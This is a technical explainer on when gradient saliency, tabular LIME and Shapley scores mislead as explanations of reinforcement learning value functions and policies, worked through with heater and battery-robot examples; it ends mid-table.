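# Gradient saliency and local linear attribution for value functions: when feature-importance scores mislead

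## Agents, value functions and feature-importance scores

Feature-importance scores are numbers meant to show how much each input to a trained machine-learning model matters to its output. Researchers first computed them for image classifiers, and since the mid-2010s have also computed them for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring them reward. An agent that plays a video game from raw pixels usually chooses its actions with a neural network that has far too many parameters for anyone to read. Researchers hope to learn what the agent relies on by looking for the inputs with large scores.

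Two well-known scores, the gradient of the agent's output and the slopes of a straight-line fit around one state, measure only how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input. They can therefore be near zero for an input that matters a great deal and very high for one that matters little.

### A heater as an agent

A controller that switches an electric heater on or off every ten minutes is an example of an agent. The state is what the agent observes at one moment. Here it consists of three features, which are the room temperature, the outdoor temperature, and the reading of an occupancy sensor (1 when somebody is home, 0 otherwise). For a game-playing agent, the state is one or more screen images, and a feature is a pixel or a region of the image. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. In this example, the trained controller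 turns the heater on when the room is below 19 °C if somebody is home, and below 12 °C if the house is empty.

After every action the environment hands back a reward, in this case minus the cost of the electricity, minus a penalty if somebody is sitting in a cold room. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment onward,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

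The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and follows the policy afterwards. Many agents learn an estimate of Q and take the action with the highest value. The action gap is the difference in Q between two actions, which is how much expected return the agent loses by taking the worse one in that state.

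In an invented example, it is −5 °C outside and 18.9 °C inside, and somebody is home. Q(s, on) is −4.00 euros and Q(s, off) is −4.02 euros. The policy picks "on", so V(s) is −4.00 euros. The action gap is only two cents because leaving the heater off for another ten minutes hardly matters when the controller will switch it on at the next step.

Real agents can also have action gaps this small relative to their values. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained a standard agent on the Atari game Seaquest and found an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the values of the best and second-best actions, against an average state value of about 15. They noted that with gaps this small, a little noise in the learning updates could reorder the actions. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) reported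 experiments in which the size of the gap was central to how well an agent performs when it acts on approximate values. The part of Q that determines the agent's action may therefore be small, and a score computed on V or Q may mostly reflect the rest.

### Three families of score

Gradient saliency is the magnitude of the partial derivative of an output with respect to a feature. For example, the saliency of outdoor temperature for V is how fast V would change if the temperature changed slightly and all other features stayed fixed. Computing it requires access to the network's internals, but one backward pass gives the scores for all features.

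Local linear regression needs only the agent's outputs. The researcher samples points around one state, records the agent's output at each, gives nearby points more weight, and fits a linear model whose slopes serve as the scores. The best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and colleagues (2016) introduced for classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?*. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a later study of LIME's uncertainty, gives the usual interpretation that features with large coefficients are important for that one prediction. The researcher chooses the window width, which is how far from the state to sample.

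Perturbation saliency uses larger input changes than gradient saliency. The researcher blurs, masks or replaces a feature and measures how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image to see which parts of the scene a classifier needed. Greydanus and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted the idea to agents. They blurred one patch of the game screen at a time, which they interpret as adding uncertainty about what is there, and drew separate maps for the policy and the value estimate. The result depends on what the researcher puts in the feature's place, since a blurred ball and a missing ball are different inputs.

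In all three families, the researcher must also choose whether to explain V, Q for one action, or the probability of an action. This choice is easy to overlook once the map is made.

### One score, three questions

People who look at an importance score usually want to know one of three things: what small change would make the agent act differently, what the predicted return depends on, or how much actual return the agent would lose if it could no longer observe the feature.

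The heater gives a different answer each time. At 18.9 °C, a rise of 0.2 degrees in the room flips the action from "on" to "off", so the small change that alters the action is in the room temperature. The predicted return depends heavily on the weather. If it were +10 °C outside, V might be −1.50 euros instead of −4.00, although the controller would follow exactly the same rule. And the policy never consults the outdoor temperature, so a broken outdoor thermometer would cost the household nothing. A broken occupancy sensor would be expensive, because the controller would either heat an empty house or leave the residents at 12 °C, and yet no small change to the sensor's reading has any meaning. (A broken indoor thermometer would be expensive too. The answers can overlap, they just don't have to.)

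Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, work through three cases in which the mismatch is exact. They score features with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

In a two-by-two grid with a goal beyond the top row, each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10, so going north is worth 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. Someone who does not know where the agent is would predict 8.5, the average over the four squares. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is already known, so the row coordinate gets a score of −0.5. Knowing the row changes the prediction but not the agent's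 behavior, because north is the best move in every square. An agent in the bottom row that could not see its row would still go north and collect 8.

The reverse error occurs in noughts and crosses. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value function is zero in every position, and every square gets a score of zero. In the position that Beechey and colleagues show, the opponent has two marks that the agent must block. A player who could not see those marks could lose, but a score computed on V cannot reflect this, because V is the value for a player who always sees the whole board.

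Feature-importance scores for the policy can also fail to show which features matter to performance. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where left and right lead to equally short routes. Its policy is to turn left if there is a road sign and right otherwise. The sign determines the action, so it rightly gets a large score as an explanation of behaviour. But the action gap is zero, so the sign adds nothing to performance.

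These toy problems have exact solutions, but they don't show how often the answers diverge in a large trained agent. They do show that crude measurement doesn't cause the divergence. Shapley values are not slopes and account for every combination of known and unknown features, but computing them on the wrong output still answers the wrong question. Gradients have additional problems, such as very large values near a point where the action switches.

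Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give a longer treatment in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They divide what is to be explained into behaviour, predictions and outcomes, and argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents conflated these or left unclear which one they meant. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the same division. "Behaviour" in their sense is a little wider than the question about small changes, since they ask what happens to the action when a feature is unknown. The narrower question is closer to what Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, call a counterfactual explanation, which asks how an input x, for which the model chose y, could change so that the model would choose something else. A counterfactual method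 searches for that altered input directly, while an importance score indicates it only indirectly.

### From photographs to Atari

Gradient saliency for deep networks goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013). They credit Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar earlier technique. They started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it with a linear function near one photograph and interpreted its weights the same way. They also gave a second, more careful interpretation, in which a high score marks the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

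They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a public competition. Their network, which had never seen a location label, had a 46.4% error rate, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained for the task. This is decent evidence that the maps contain information about the object's location. Similar evidence is seldom available for agents, because a video game frame has no label for what the decision was based on, whereas the location of a dog in a photograph is known.

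Wang and colleagues brought the method to agents two years later, in the paper that also reported the Seaquest figures. Their subject was a new network design. A dueling network splits in two after its shared image-processing layers: one stream estimates V, and the other estimates the advantage of each action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average. To see what the two streams had learned, they computed for every pixel

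$$|\nabla_s \hat V(s)| \quad\text{and}\quad |\nabla_s \hat A(s, a^*)|,$$

where a* is the action with the highest advantage, and laid the results in red over frames of the racing game Enduro.

Wang and colleagues printed the maps for two frames. When the road ahead was empty, the value map was bright along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display, while the advantage map was almost blank. When a car was immediately in front, the advantage map was bright on the car. They wrote that the value stream "learns to pay attention to the road" and that the advantage stream responds to it only when a collision threatens. This account is appealing, and it separates the predicted return from the choice of action, which many later maps do not. The evidence for it is thin, because both frames come from one game and were chosen to illustrate a design, and there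 was no test of whether the agent would drive differently if the bright regions changed.

The maps also need some care because the network computes Q(s,a) by adding the two streams and subtracting the average advantage over all actions. Averaging Q over the actions cancels the advantage terms and leaves the output of the value stream. The value map therefore reflects the average Q over all actions, including bad ones, whereas V for an agent that always takes its best action is the highest Q. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction makes the streams lose their original meaning, but they kept it because it made training more stable. The difference may be small where the actions have similar values, but nothing guarantees that.

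The practice still spread quickly. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) shows gradient maps of both value and policy for an agent in a shooting game. It interprets the maps as showing where the network "pays more attention", and concludes from bright areas around a monster that the network is learning reasonably.

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, revisited the value and advantage streams in agents for Breakout and Seaquest. They judged plain gradients very poorly suited to debugging because they were so noisy. They had more success with guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass. In one agent that already scored above 3,000 points, the gradients on the value side were strong but chaotic, which led them to two programming errors that were not apparent from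 the score. Saliency maps can evidently help find bugs, but it is harder to show that they can identify which feature a working agent's decision depends on.

### How common the scores are now

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Ninety of them explain single actions, and 54 of those use feature importance. Thirty-two of the 54 use saliency maps: 15 rely on attention mechanisms (modules that weight parts of the image inside the network), 10 on perturbation and seven on gradients. Another 13 papers use SHAP, a software package that approximates Shapley values. Only three use LIME, one of them on a heating and ventilation controller, and five construct counterfactual states.

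The figure for gradients probably understates their everyday use. Saulières states that his coverage of saliency maps is not exhaustive, and his seven gradient papers include neither the dueling-network paper nor *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, presumably because both use the maps only to illustrate work on something else. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps for agents as primarily an exploratory tool, with most studies focused on new kinds of map or on agents with built-in attention. Only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning compare their explanations with those of another method from the field.

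## Mathematical analysis of gradients and local linear fits

### Computing a gradient score

Let f be the output to explain and s = (s₁, …, s_d) the state, with d features. The partial derivative of f with respect to feature j is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(s_1,\dots,s_j+h,\dots,s_d)-f(s)}{h}.$$

A neural network is a chain of simple functions, so a program can find all d derivatives together. It runs the state forward through the layers and stores each layer's output. It then applies the chain rule, working backward from the final output and multiplying by each layer's derivative.

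Gradient saliency takes the absolute value of the derivative, so it doesn't show whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Some researchers keep the sign to preserve this information. Another variant, gradient times input, multiplies the derivative by the feature's current value to give s_j · ∂f/∂s_j. For a linear function with no constant term, these products add up to the output, which makes them look like shares of it. The products generally don't add up to the output for other functions.

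All of these scores depend on how the features are coded. In the heater example, V was −4.00 euros at −5 °C outside and would be −1.50 euros at +10 °C. If V is linear between those temperatures, its slope is 2.50/15, or about 0.167 euros per degree. Suppose V also rises by 0.12 euros for each degree of room temperature, so that outdoor temperature has the higher saliency. If we replace the outdoor thermometer with one that reports Fahrenheit, and adjust the controller's first layer so that it behaves exactly as before, the outdoor slope drops to 0.093 because a Fahrenheit degree is 5/9 of a Celsius degree. Room temperature then has the higher saliency. In general, multiplying a feature by c divides its derivative by c, so the choice of units can give any feature with a nonzero slope the highest saliency.

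The choice of unit matters little for agents that play from the screen, since pixels share a unit, but it is a serious problem for agents whose state mixes positions, speeds, angles and switches. The usual remedy is to multiply each slope by the feature's standard deviation over some set of states, which gives the same number in either unit. The ranking then depends on that set of states, since outdoor temperature varies more over a year than over January. The remedy also does little for the occupancy sensor, because the network's derivative for that input describes small changes, such as from 1 to 0.99, that the sensor never makes.

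Rescaling a feature doesn't change gradient times input, because the factor c cancels, but moving the zero point of its scale does. At −5 °C the outdoor score is −0.83 euros, but with the same temperature expressed as 23 °F, it is +2.13 euros. At 0 °C the Celsius score is zero, however steep V is. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the problem with two networks that classify handwritten digits and compute the same function, one from pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from pixels coded from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical maps for both, while gradient times input gave different ones.

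### Fitting a line around one state

Local linear regression replaces the derivative with a fit to sampled outputs. To explain the state s⁰, the researcher does the following:

1. Sample n states s⁽¹⁾, …, s⁽ⁿ⁾ around s⁰, for example by adding random noise to each feature.
2. Query the agent at each one and record the output yᵢ = f(s⁽ⁱ⁾).
3. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance from s⁰, commonly πᵢ = exp(−‖s⁽ⁱ⁾ − s⁰‖² / 2ν²), where ν is the window width.
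4. Find the intercept b₀ and slopes b₁, …, b_d that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( y_i - b_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} b_j\,(s^{(i)}_j - s^0_j) \Big)^2 .$$

The last step has a closed-form solution. If X is the matrix whose rows hold a 1 followed by the differences s⁽ⁱ⁾ − s⁰, and W is the diagonal matrix of weights, the coefficients are (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy. The inverse exists only if there are enough samples and they vary independently in every feature. Changing a feature's units changes its slope, as it does for gradients. It also changes the distance, so switching one thermometer to Fahrenheit alters which samples count as near.

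How close the slopes are to the gradient depends on the window. Take a single feature, write u for the distance from s⁰, and let the weighted samples follow a normal distribution around s⁰ with standard deviation h. With many samples the fitted slope is E[u f(s⁰+u)]/h². Expanding f as a Taylor series and using E[u²] = h² and E[u⁴] = 3h⁴ gives

$$b = f'(s^0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f'''(s^0)\,h^2 + \dots$$

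The even-order terms of the Taylor expansion cancel in the fitted slope because the window is symmetric. The slope therefore approaches the derivative as the window shrinks, and for a smooth function the difference between them falls with the square of the width. At a finite width, this difference can account for the entire fitted slope. For example, f(u) = u³ has a derivative of zero at u = 0, but a linear fit there with a Gaussian window of standard deviation h has a slope of 3h².

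The limit holds only if the function is differentiable at s⁰, enough samples fall inside the shrinking window, and the outputs are nearly noise-free. A fixed set of samples eventually leaves the window nearly empty. Random noise of size τ in each output adds an error of about τ/(h√n) to the slope, so halving h requires four times as many samples to keep that error the same. A network's output for a given state is usually deterministic, but sampled actions and returns from actual episodes contain plenty of noise.

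There is a tidier way to describe what the fit does at a finite width. For a normal window and a smooth f, integration by parts turns E[u f(s⁰+u)]/h² into E[f′(s⁰+u)], which is the average derivative over the window. The regression slope is a blurred gradient, then, and much the same thing as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. (A jump in f adds a term of its own, and that term grows as the window narrows.)

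### What tabular LIME computes

The standard LIME package for tabular data departs from this procedure in a way that breaks the link with the gradient. It starts with a reference dataset, which for an agent could be a log of visited states, and divides the range of each feature into bins with equal numbers of points (four bins by default). For each artificial sample, it picks a random bin for every feature and then draws a value inside that bin. For the regression, it replaces each value with a 1 if it fell in the same bin as the explained state and a 0 if it did not. A LIME coefficient for outdoor temperature therefore estimates the difference in V, in euros, between the explained state's temperature bin and the other bins, rather than a slope in euros per degree.

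Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the coefficients exactly for a slightly simplified version, with normally distributed reference data and weights that fall with ordinary distance. They assumed a linear f with slopes a₁, …, a_d. Their formula contains several Gaussian integrals, but it reduces to

$$\beta_j = a_j \,\big( m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}} \big),$$

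where the two terms in the bracket are the weighted average of feature j over the samples inside the state's bin and over the samples outside it. The bracket doesn't depend on f. So each coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative, and a feature that f does not use gets zero, apart from sampling noise.

However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of which had no effect. The two active features have equal and opposite slopes, but at a window width of 1 their LIME coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. A reader would conclude that the first feature mattered nearly three times as much as the second. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

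The bracket can also be zero. This happens when the weighted samples sit symmetrically around the middle of the bin, because the average inside then equals the average outside. Let c_j be the bin's midpoint, μ_j the mean of the reference data and σ its standard deviation. Solving for the width gives

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\, \frac{s^0_j - c_j}{c_j - \mu_j},$$

which has a solution whenever the midpoint lies strictly between the state's value and the mean. In the example with two active features, moving the width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation altogether, although f depended on it as strongly as ever. The window was not too narrow, since the first feature kept a nonzero coefficient. It had merely hit the width at which the second feature's bracket is zero, and the explanation gave that feature the same score as the eight that f ignores.

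The heater shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the recorded outdoor temperatures have a mean of 5 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C, and the outdoor temperature in the state to explain is exactly 0 °C. The quartile bin then runs from −0.4 °C to 5 °C. V rises by 0.167 euros per degree everywhere, but the formula gives a coefficient of +0.37 euros with a window width of 4 °C, zero with 7.4 °C, and −0.44 euros with 20 °C. With a wide window, LIME compares this cool band with mostly warmer ones, and V really is lower in the cool band. The negative coefficient is correct for that comparison, but many people would take it to mean that warmer weather lowers V, which is false.

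Shrinking the window does not recover the gradient either. Once the window is much narrower than the bin, every sample with appreciable weight lies in the state's own bin and has a row of ones, so the regression fits a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the fitted model's prediction at the explained state generally differs from f's value there, even when f is linear and the number of samples is large. Their proofs cover only linear functions, but they argue that a function with limited curvature should behave similarly if the window is not too wide, and their test on a nonlinear house-price model roughly agreed with the theory.

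Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) drops most of the simplifications and analyses the package's default settings for any bounded f. The default weight depends on how many features fall outside the state's bins, not on distance, so two points that almost touch can count as far apart if a bin edge runs between them. This also helpfully makes the choice of units irrelevant, since the bin edges move with the scale. As the window grows very wide, each coefficient approaches the average output in the state's own bin minus the average output over the other bins. As the window shrinks to nothing, all the coefficients go to zero. In between, they can change sign, which the two researchers found for one of the first four features of a model trained on wine data and called worrying.

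LIME also gives all states in the same combination of bins the same explanation, up to sampling noise, because it uses the state only to look up its bins. If the bin for room temperature runs from 18 °C to 20 °C, the heater's states at 18.9 °C and 19.1 °C receive the same scores, although the controller heats in one and not in the other. Two states on either side of a bin edge may get quite different scores even if the agent treats them alike, because the edges are set from the reference data.

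For a linear f with default weights, the coefficients don't depend on the window width, so tuning the width can no longer cancel a feature, but changing the number of bins can. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model of ten features, with reference data spread evenly from −10 to 10, and explained a state near the centre. The coefficients were sizeable with four bins but all near zero with five, because the state then fell in the middle bin and the other bins balanced one another.

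The favourable findings are that unused features still get zero, the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations, and small changes in f produce limited changes in the coefficients. The exact formulas describe the large-sample limit, and they require an impractical number of samples when the window is narrower than about 1 and there are more than ten dimensions. The default window is wide enough to avoid this. LIME's independent sampling of each feature is a bigger limitation for agents than the mathematics suggests, because LIME will query the controller about combinations that may never occur while the agent runs, such as a freezing day with a hot room and nobody home.

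Whether this analysis applies to a published score depends on the implementation. Garreau and von Luxburg mention one R package that skips the binning and another that sets bins separately for each explained point. They cite a 2021 result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without bins gives explanations close to those of gradient-based methods, as expected from the Taylor argument. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the sampling distribution as part of the score's definition, because it determines what "local" means, and ask authors to report it. That seems right, because "we used LIME" does not specify a calculation.

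### Which output to differentiate

The analysis so far took f as given. For an agent, f could be V, Q for some action, the advantage of an action, a policy logit or a probability, and the feature scores for these functions can disagree completely.

The advantage was A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), and the gradients add in the same way:

$$\nabla_s Q(s,a) = \nabla_s V(s) + \nabla_s A(s,a).$$

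The agent's choice between actions a and b depends on the difference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), which equals A(s,a) − A(s,b) because V(s) cancels. A feature that shifts the value of every action by the same amount therefore contributes to the gradient of each Q but doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

The heater's outdoor thermometer is such a feature. From the earlier numbers, the action gap is 2 cents at 18.9 °C and zero at the 19 °C threshold, so it falls by 0.20 euros per degree of room temperature. Together with the slopes assumed above, this gives:

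| Output | Outdoor temperature (euros per °C) | Room temperature (euros per °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s, on) | 0.167 | 0.12 |
| Q(s, off) | 0.167 | 0.32 |
| Q(s, on) − Q(s, off) | 0 | −0.20 |

A saliency map of Q for the chosen action, "on", ranks the weather first. But the weather has no effect on the decision, so it would be wrong to read the map as showing that the controller turned the heater on because of the weather.

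The shared part of Q can also change without changing behaviour. Suppose the electricity company starts paying the household a cold-weather rebate that depends only on the outdoor temperature. The controller cannot influence the weather, so the rebate adds the same amount to the value of both actions and the best policy stays the same. V's slope with respect to outdoor temperature may shrink, vanish or reverse, depending on the size of the rebate. An explanation of V should change because the expected return has changed, but an explanation of the decision should not.

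How much this matters in large agents is an empirical question. A small difference can still have a steep slope, so although the action gaps in Seaquest were tiny next to the state values, a map of Q there is not necessarily close to a map of V.

Differentiating the advantage of the chosen action doesn't help if the agent always takes its best action. V(s) then equals the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is zero in every state, and its gradient is zero for every feature. The dueling network avoids this by subtracting the plain average over actions, so with two actions, the better one's advantage is half the gap between their Q-values. With many actions, the network compares the best one with an average that includes actions the agent would never consider. The difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions is usually closer to what people want to know,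 though the second-best action can change from state to state.

Policy networks have a similar problem in a purer form. Such a network produces a number z_a for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}.$$

Adding any function g(s) to all the logits multiplies the softmax numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(s), which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this observation about image classifiers, whose training loss depends only on the softmax output and so does not favor one g over another. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". The common part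 of the Q-values, by contrast, has to match the expected return, so its gradient does carry information, but about how that return varies with the state rather than why one action is preferred to another.

It is easy to make logit-based heatmaps misleading on purpose. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered copy of VGG19, a standard image classifier, that outputs the same probabilities as the original. Heatmaps computed from its logits at the last convolutional layer highlight the upper left corner of the picture whatever the class, while those computed from its probabilities are unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out, without measuring it, that two ordinary training runs could in principle also produce networks with equal outputs and very different logit gradients.

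However, logit maps of ordinary classifiers often look sensible. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the results of gradient methods vary considerably between logits and probabilities, with better localization for logits. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit maps look sensible because logits can be read as describing, up to a constant, how likely an image is within each class, and training may happen to bring that implicit description closer to the real images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training term that improves the match. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Worsening the match made the gradients less structured and less explanatory. If they are right, a logit map may outline a dog because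 the network has a rough model of what dog pictures look like, which need not be what separates dogs from wolves. The experiments used only classifiers, so the findings may not carry over to policy logits.

Probabilities avoid the arbitrary g but bring in a factor of their own. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \pi_a}{\partial s_j} = \pi_a \sum_b \pi_b \left( \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial s_j} - \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial s_j} \right).$$

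The expression depends only on differences between logits, so g cancels. With two actions, it equals the slope of the logit difference times π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when both actions have probability 0.5 and about 0.001 when one has probability 0.999. This factor is the same for all features, so it doesn't change their ranking within a state, but it makes maps from states with near-even probabilities incomparable with maps from states where one action is almost certain. With more than two actions, the weighting by probability can also reorder the features, because unlikely alternatives contribute little. The difference between two logits has neither the free g nor the shrinking factor, and is the policy network's counterpart to the difference between two Q-values in a value network.

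### What a reader can infer from a score

Two theoretical papers set limits on what someone can conclude from the scores alone about how the agent would respond to a changed input, even after the researcher has chosen the units, the window and the output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to f(s) minus the average output over a baseline, which may be a single reference input or a whole data set. It is linear if, whenever f is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, feature j gets the same score as it would if f were its function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input) have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem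 does not cover it.

Suppose V is the sum of a function of outdoor temperature and a function of everything else, and the baseline is +10 °C. Linearity and completeness together require the score for −5 °C to equal the difference in V between the two temperatures, −2.50 euros. If V rises with temperature near −5 °C, a different temperature function could instead make it fall between −7 and −3 °C and then climb more steeply, with the same values at −5 and +10 °C. The score would be the same for both functions, so it doesn't show whether slightly warmer weather than −5 °C would raise or lower V.

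The theorem generalises this. It assumes that feature j can take a continuous range of values around the state, that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions that can have any chosen behaviour near the state and still meet the required values elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones) satisfy the last condition. The theorem concerns tests that use the scores to decide between two local behaviours, such as "V rises with this feature" and "V falls with it". Bilodeau and colleagues measure such a test by its worst error rates over all models that fit each description, and show that no test based on the scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising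 the feature raises the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to it. They quote a study of clinical trials that made the second of these invalid inferences by taking Shapley values near zero to identify eligibility criteria with no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often these methods would mislead when applied to a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a calculation over randomly drawn polynomials and with experiments on eight standard tabular and image data sets, where the methods also failed to identify local behaviour on average. None of the models in those experiments was a reinforcement learning agent. The theorem is also not an objection to using SHAP to break down the difference between a prediction and a baseline, which is the purpose of completeness. Sarpong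 and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, but the theorem establishes only that a method with these two properties is unreliable for one kind of question.

The plain gradient does better on questions about very small changes, because it measures their effect by definition. Bilodeau and colleagues call its failures well understood. It becomes unreliable when the change of interest is larger than the neighbourhood it describes. For larger changes, they recommend querying the model at many altered inputs and examining the outputs directly, which can outperform more elaborate methods in their setting.

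In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation is informative, a more general question that does cover gradients. Suppose an outsider knows only that f belongs to some class of functions, and learns the value f(s⁰). The explanation then lets the outsider rule out all functions that would have produced a different one. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is strictly less complex than the set of all functions in the class that agree with f(s⁰). They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on n random points.

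How informative the gradient is depends on what the outsider already knew about f. If f is known to be linear, its value and gradient at one point determine it completely. If f may be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative at all. The proof takes the function that best matches the random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around s⁰ that contains none of the random points, so that it has the required gradient at s⁰. The changed function matches the labels just as well. The outsider can therefore rule out many functions but learns nothing about any state other than s⁰.

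Gradients can be uninformative even when the function is nearly linear. Günther and colleagues show this for functions that stay within a small distance ε of a straight line but may wiggle inside that band. A ripple of height ε and frequency k has slopes of up to εk, which can be arbitrarily large even when the ripple is too small to see on a plot. A regression over a window much wider than the ripples would average most of them out, and theorems support this. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) bounds how much scores computed by removing features can change when one model replaces another with nearly the same outputs. Garreau and von Luxburg give a similar bound for tabular LIME, which loosens rapidly as the window narrows. A wider window therefore makes the scores more stable, but they then describe the function over a wider region. Günther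 and colleagues expect their negative results to extend to gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods, but say that integrated gradients might behave differently.

Gradients become informative once the class excludes sudden changes. A limit on how steep f can be does not suffice. There must also be a limit on how fast the gradient changes from place to place. Alternatively, whoever supplies the explanation can supply that limit for the region around s⁰, in the form of a radius r and a constant δ such that the gradients at any two points within r of s⁰ differ by at most δ times their distance. Calculus then gives

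$$\big| f(s) - f(s^0) - \nabla f(s^0)\cdot(s - s^0) \big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\,\|s - s^0\|^2$$

for every state s in the region. If the heater's V has an outdoor slope of 0.167 euros per degree, and δ is 0.01 over a radius of at least 5 °C, then warming by 5 degrees raises V by 0.83 euros, give or take 0.125. A slope of zero under the same conditions would mean that 5 degrees of warming cannot change V by more than 12.5 cents. Without δ, a slope of zero puts no limit on the effect of any change that is large enough to notice.

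An explanation counts as "informative" if it gives any strict reduction in complexity, however small, and the theorems don't quantify that reduction. They also assume an outsider who has only a value and a score, whereas a researcher with the network's weights can query it as often as she likes. A gradient that fails the informativeness test is still the exact rate of change at s⁰.

In practice, δ is hard to obtain. Comparing gradients at a few hundred points near s⁰ can show that a proposed δ is too small, but it cannot prove that one is large enough, because the gradient may change abruptly between the points. This happens in ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within each of a very large number of regions and have gradients that jump at the borders. Inside one region, δ is zero and the gradient describes the function perfectly. For a ball that contains a border where the slope changes,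 no finite δ exists.

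## Worked analysis of large scores at decision thresholds

A decision threshold is a feature value at which the agent's preferred action changes. Scores computed on the policy tend to peak at thresholds, because a small change in the input can flip the action there. But at many thresholds the two actions have almost the same value, so the flip barely affects the agent's expected return. A hypothetical robot with one feature illustrates this problem, and adding a second feature shows that scores at a threshold can also rank features in the wrong order.

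### A robot with a low battery

A robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its state is its battery charge x, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and at each decision it either drives to the charger or continues with its deliveries. The action values are

$$Q(\text{recharge}) = 5, \qquad Q(\text{continue}) = 2 + 10x.$$

The two are equal at x = 0.3, so the robot should recharge below that level and continue above it.

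Suppose the robot uses a softmax policy, with Q/T in place of the logits. The temperature T sets how often the robot tries the action it thinks is worse. With T = 0.2, the probability of continuing and its slope are

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(x-0.3)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx} = 50\,p(1-p).$$

| Charge x | Probability of continuing | Slope of the probability | Slope of V | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
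| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0023 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0 below, 10 above | 0 |
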